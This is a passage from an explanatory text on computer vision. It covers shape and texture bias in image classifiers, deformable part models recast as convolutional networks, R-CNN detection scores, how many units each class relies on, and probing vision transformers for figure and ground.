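| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The researchers conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture, and that modern training makes them rely less on local shape. ResNet-50 more than doubled its score on the 6×6 shuffle when trained with a newer recipe.

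These results conflict less with BagNets than the paper's title suggests. The tiles of a 6×6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of the 33-pixel patches in a photograph lie entirely within one tile. Shuffling the tiles therefore breaks up nearly all the evidence BagNet-33 would use. With a 3×3 grid, over 40% of these patches stay intact, and the basic ResNet-50 keeps most of its accuracy. Both experiments therefore suggest that the networks rely on patterns a few dozen pixels across. Part of the dispute is over whether to call these patterns texture. Geirhos and colleagues count a field of repeated bottles as texture, while Burgert and colleagues reserve the word for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail.

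Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that many cue-conflict images are hard for anyone to read. People's agreement about the texture category was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. The shape-bias ratio also hides large differences between models. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that names them in 80% and 20%.

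REFINED-BIAS replaces cue-conflict images with separate images for shape and texture. It has ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as brain coral. The score for each cue is the average of 1/*r*, where *r* is the rank of the correct label in the model's predictions. For example, ranks of 1, 2 and 10 give (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had a texture preference of 0.49, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. However, this result depends on which categories the researchers chose and how easy their images are, so 0.49 is not an absolute measure of what the network prefers when both cues are present.

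Recent models lean towards shape. All six versions of OpenCLIP and DINOv2 that Kim and colleagues tested significantly preferred shape on REFINED-BIAS. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to score higher on both shape and texture. CLIP's results were also close to people's in every column of the table above. However, most pretrained networks still failed when Lonnqvist and colleagues broke the outlines into short pieces, so a preference for shape doesn't mean that a model sees outlines as people do.

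### Deformable part models

Deformable part models, the leading classical detectors around 2010, represent spatial layout explicitly, whereas bags of visual words record it crudely or not at all. A model of a bicycle seen from the side has a coarse template for the whole object, called the root filter, and several finer templates for parts such as the wheels. Each template is a filter that slides over HOG cells instead of pixels. Each part has a preferred position relative to the root, and the detection score falls as the part moves away from it.

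For a root at position *s*, the score in one dimension is

score(*s*) = *F*₀(*s*) + Σₚ max_q [*F*ₚ(*q*) − *d*ₚ(*q* − *s* − *v*ₚ)], with *d*ₚ(*r*) = *a*ₚ*r*² + *b*ₚ*r*

Here *F*₀ is the root's response, *F*ₚ is the response of part *p*, and *v*ₚ is the part's preferred offset. Training determines the templates and the penalty parameters *a*ₚ and *b*ₚ.

Suppose the front-wheel template responds with 3 at its preferred position and 8 two cells away, with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0. Moving the part there incurs a penalty of 0.5 × 2² = 2, so it contributes 8 − 2 = 6, which is more than the 3 it would contribute at its preferred position. If the strong response were four cells away, the penalty would be 8 and would cancel the response, so the part would stay at its preferred position and contribute 3. The model can therefore match objects whose proportions vary moderately without counting a wheel from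 elsewhere in the picture.

A single set of templates can't cover both the side and the front of a car, so each category has several components for different views. The detector applies every component at each position and at many image sizes, and keeps the best-scoring one at each position.

### A part model as a network

Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014), in *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that each step of this detector corresponds to a network layer:

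| Part model | Network |
|---|---|
| Apply the root and part templates | Convolution |
| Find each part's best position, less the cost of moving | Distance transform pooling |
| Add the root and part responses at their offsets | Convolution with one nonzero weight per channel |
| Choose the best component | Maximum over channels |

Distance transform pooling is the only unusual layer. Ordinary max pooling, which outputs the largest response in a window, is the special case where the penalty for moving a part is zero inside the window and infinite outside it. A part model instead uses a gradual penalty and learns its shape from data. *DeepID-Net* (2014) describes a detection network with a similar pooling layer, whose penalties can be learned by backpropagation. *End-to-End Integration of a Convolutional Network, Deformable Parts Model and Non-Maximum Suppression* (2014) combines convolutional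 features with a root filter and nine parts arranged in a 3×3 grid.

The part model can be translated exactly into network layers. Combined with Mahendran and Vedaldi's network version of HOG, these layers make the classical detector a convolutional network from pixels to scores.

### Detection with HOG and with learned features

Once the part model was a network, Girshick and colleagues could replace HOG with the output of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer. They kept AlexNet's weights fixed and trained only the part model. These are the mAP scores for detection on PASCAL VOC 2007:

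| Features | Without parts | With eight parts |
|---|---|---|
| HOG | 25.2 | 33.7 |
| AlexNet, fifth layer | 43.3 | 44.4 |

The learned features raised the score by about 11 points with parts and 18 without. The HOG models had six components and the learned-feature models three, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but the extra components should have favoured HOG.

Parts added 8.5 points to HOG but only 1.1 to the learned features, probably because AlexNet's units already respond to parts. One channel, for instance, responded to faces only at about the right size, whereas HOG shows the edges of a face at any size. To test this explanation, the researchers dropped the explicit parts and took the maximum of each channel over 3×3 positions, which lets every feature move slightly without penalty. This simpler model scored 45.2, more than the one with eight parts.

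R-CNN, the system in *Rich feature hierarchies*, uses no part model. It takes about 2,000 candidate regions from each image, stretches each to a fixed size, computes its features with AlexNet, and classifies them with linear SVMs. On PASCAL VOC 2010 it reached an mAP of 50.2, or 53.7 after adjusting the boxes around the objects. The visual-word detector by Uijlings and colleagues, which used the same method to propose regions, scored 35.1, and the HOG part model scored 33.4. R-CNN also represented each region with 4,096 numbers, while the visual-word detector used 360,000.

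R-CNN had the advantage of pretraining on ImageNet. Agrawal and colleagues removed this advantage by training the network from random weights on about 13,000 labelled boxes from PASCAL VOC 2007. It reached an mAP of 40.7, compared with 54.1 with pretraining and 33.7 for the HOG part model. Much of R-CNN's lead therefore came from the additional images, but it outperformed the HOG model even without them.

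### How many units a class depends on

In a deformable part model, a wheel template is used only to detect wheels for one object category. Agrawal and colleagues examined whether units in AlexNet's fifth layer are equally specialised. They looked for "grandmother cells", a neuroscience term for cells that respond to one specific thing, such as a person's grandmother. A grandmother cell for cats would respond strongly to nearly all cats and to almost nothing else. The images that activate a unit most strongly aren't enough to identify such a cell, because a unit whose top ten images are all cats may miss most other cats.

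The researchers took each unit's largest response to an object and measured how well that response alone identified each of 20 categories. Only a few categories, including bicycles, people, cars and cats, had units that came close to being grandmother cells. The researchers then ranked all 256 units by their weights in a linear classifier and retrained it with only the highest-ranked units. The table shows how many units the classifier needed to reach a given share of its full performance.

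| Category | Units for 50% | Units for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

These numbers may be too high, since ranking by weight doesn't always find the smallest sufficient set. Still, the evidence for most categories is spread over dozens of units. This is more like a bag of visual words, in which no single word identifies an object, than a part model with eight templates. Different categories also relied on largely different units, though related categories shared more of them.

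Girshick and colleagues displayed the image regions that most strongly activated units in this layer after pooling. Some units responded to people or text, and others to red blobs or shiny reflections. One responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots, which a designer of a part model would be unlikely to combine in one template.

### Figure and ground in vision transformers

Separating an object from its background requires information about layout beyond a small patch, because a patch of plain colour could belong to either. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines whether 25 pretrained transformers represent this distinction. The researchers kept each model fixed and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to label image patches as object or background from the model's features. They trained the probes on photographs and tested them on artificial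 images without further training.

On photographs, the probes were right for 95.8% to 98.2% of patches. When the objects and backgrounds were filled with random textures or colours, the probe for BEiT-3-L, a large model trained on images and text, scored 98.6%, slightly more than on the original photographs. The probe for the weakest model, FlexiViT-B, fell to 85.8%. This test alone is not decisive, because a simple rule that was given the regions' exact borders and chose between them by area scored 94.4%.

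Such rules worked less well on more controlled images. When random shapes lay completely inside a background, the area rule scored 66.0%, while BEiT-3-L reached 98.6%. The shapes were not recognisable objects and had random textures, so the model must encode something about how the regions are arranged. A spatial pyramid can't encode this directly, because it records which cell of the image a pattern is in, not whether one region surrounds another. Untrained versions of the models did much worse on photographs, which shows that the ability comes from training.

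Other cues were weaker. When a curved border divided the image into a convex and a concave region, the best probe labelled the convex side as the object for 73.0% of patches, while simple rules reached at most 55.0%. People also tend to see convex regions as objects. For stripes with parallel edges, the best model scored 65.2%, barely above the area rule's 62.7%.

The information was usually clearest in the middle layers, but the probes can't show whether later layers use it to recognise objects. Probes trained on photographs hardly favoured symmetric regions, with a best score of 56.7%. The best of the new probes trained on the symmetry images themselves reached 81.8%, so the models encode symmetry but do not link it closely to the distinction between object and background.
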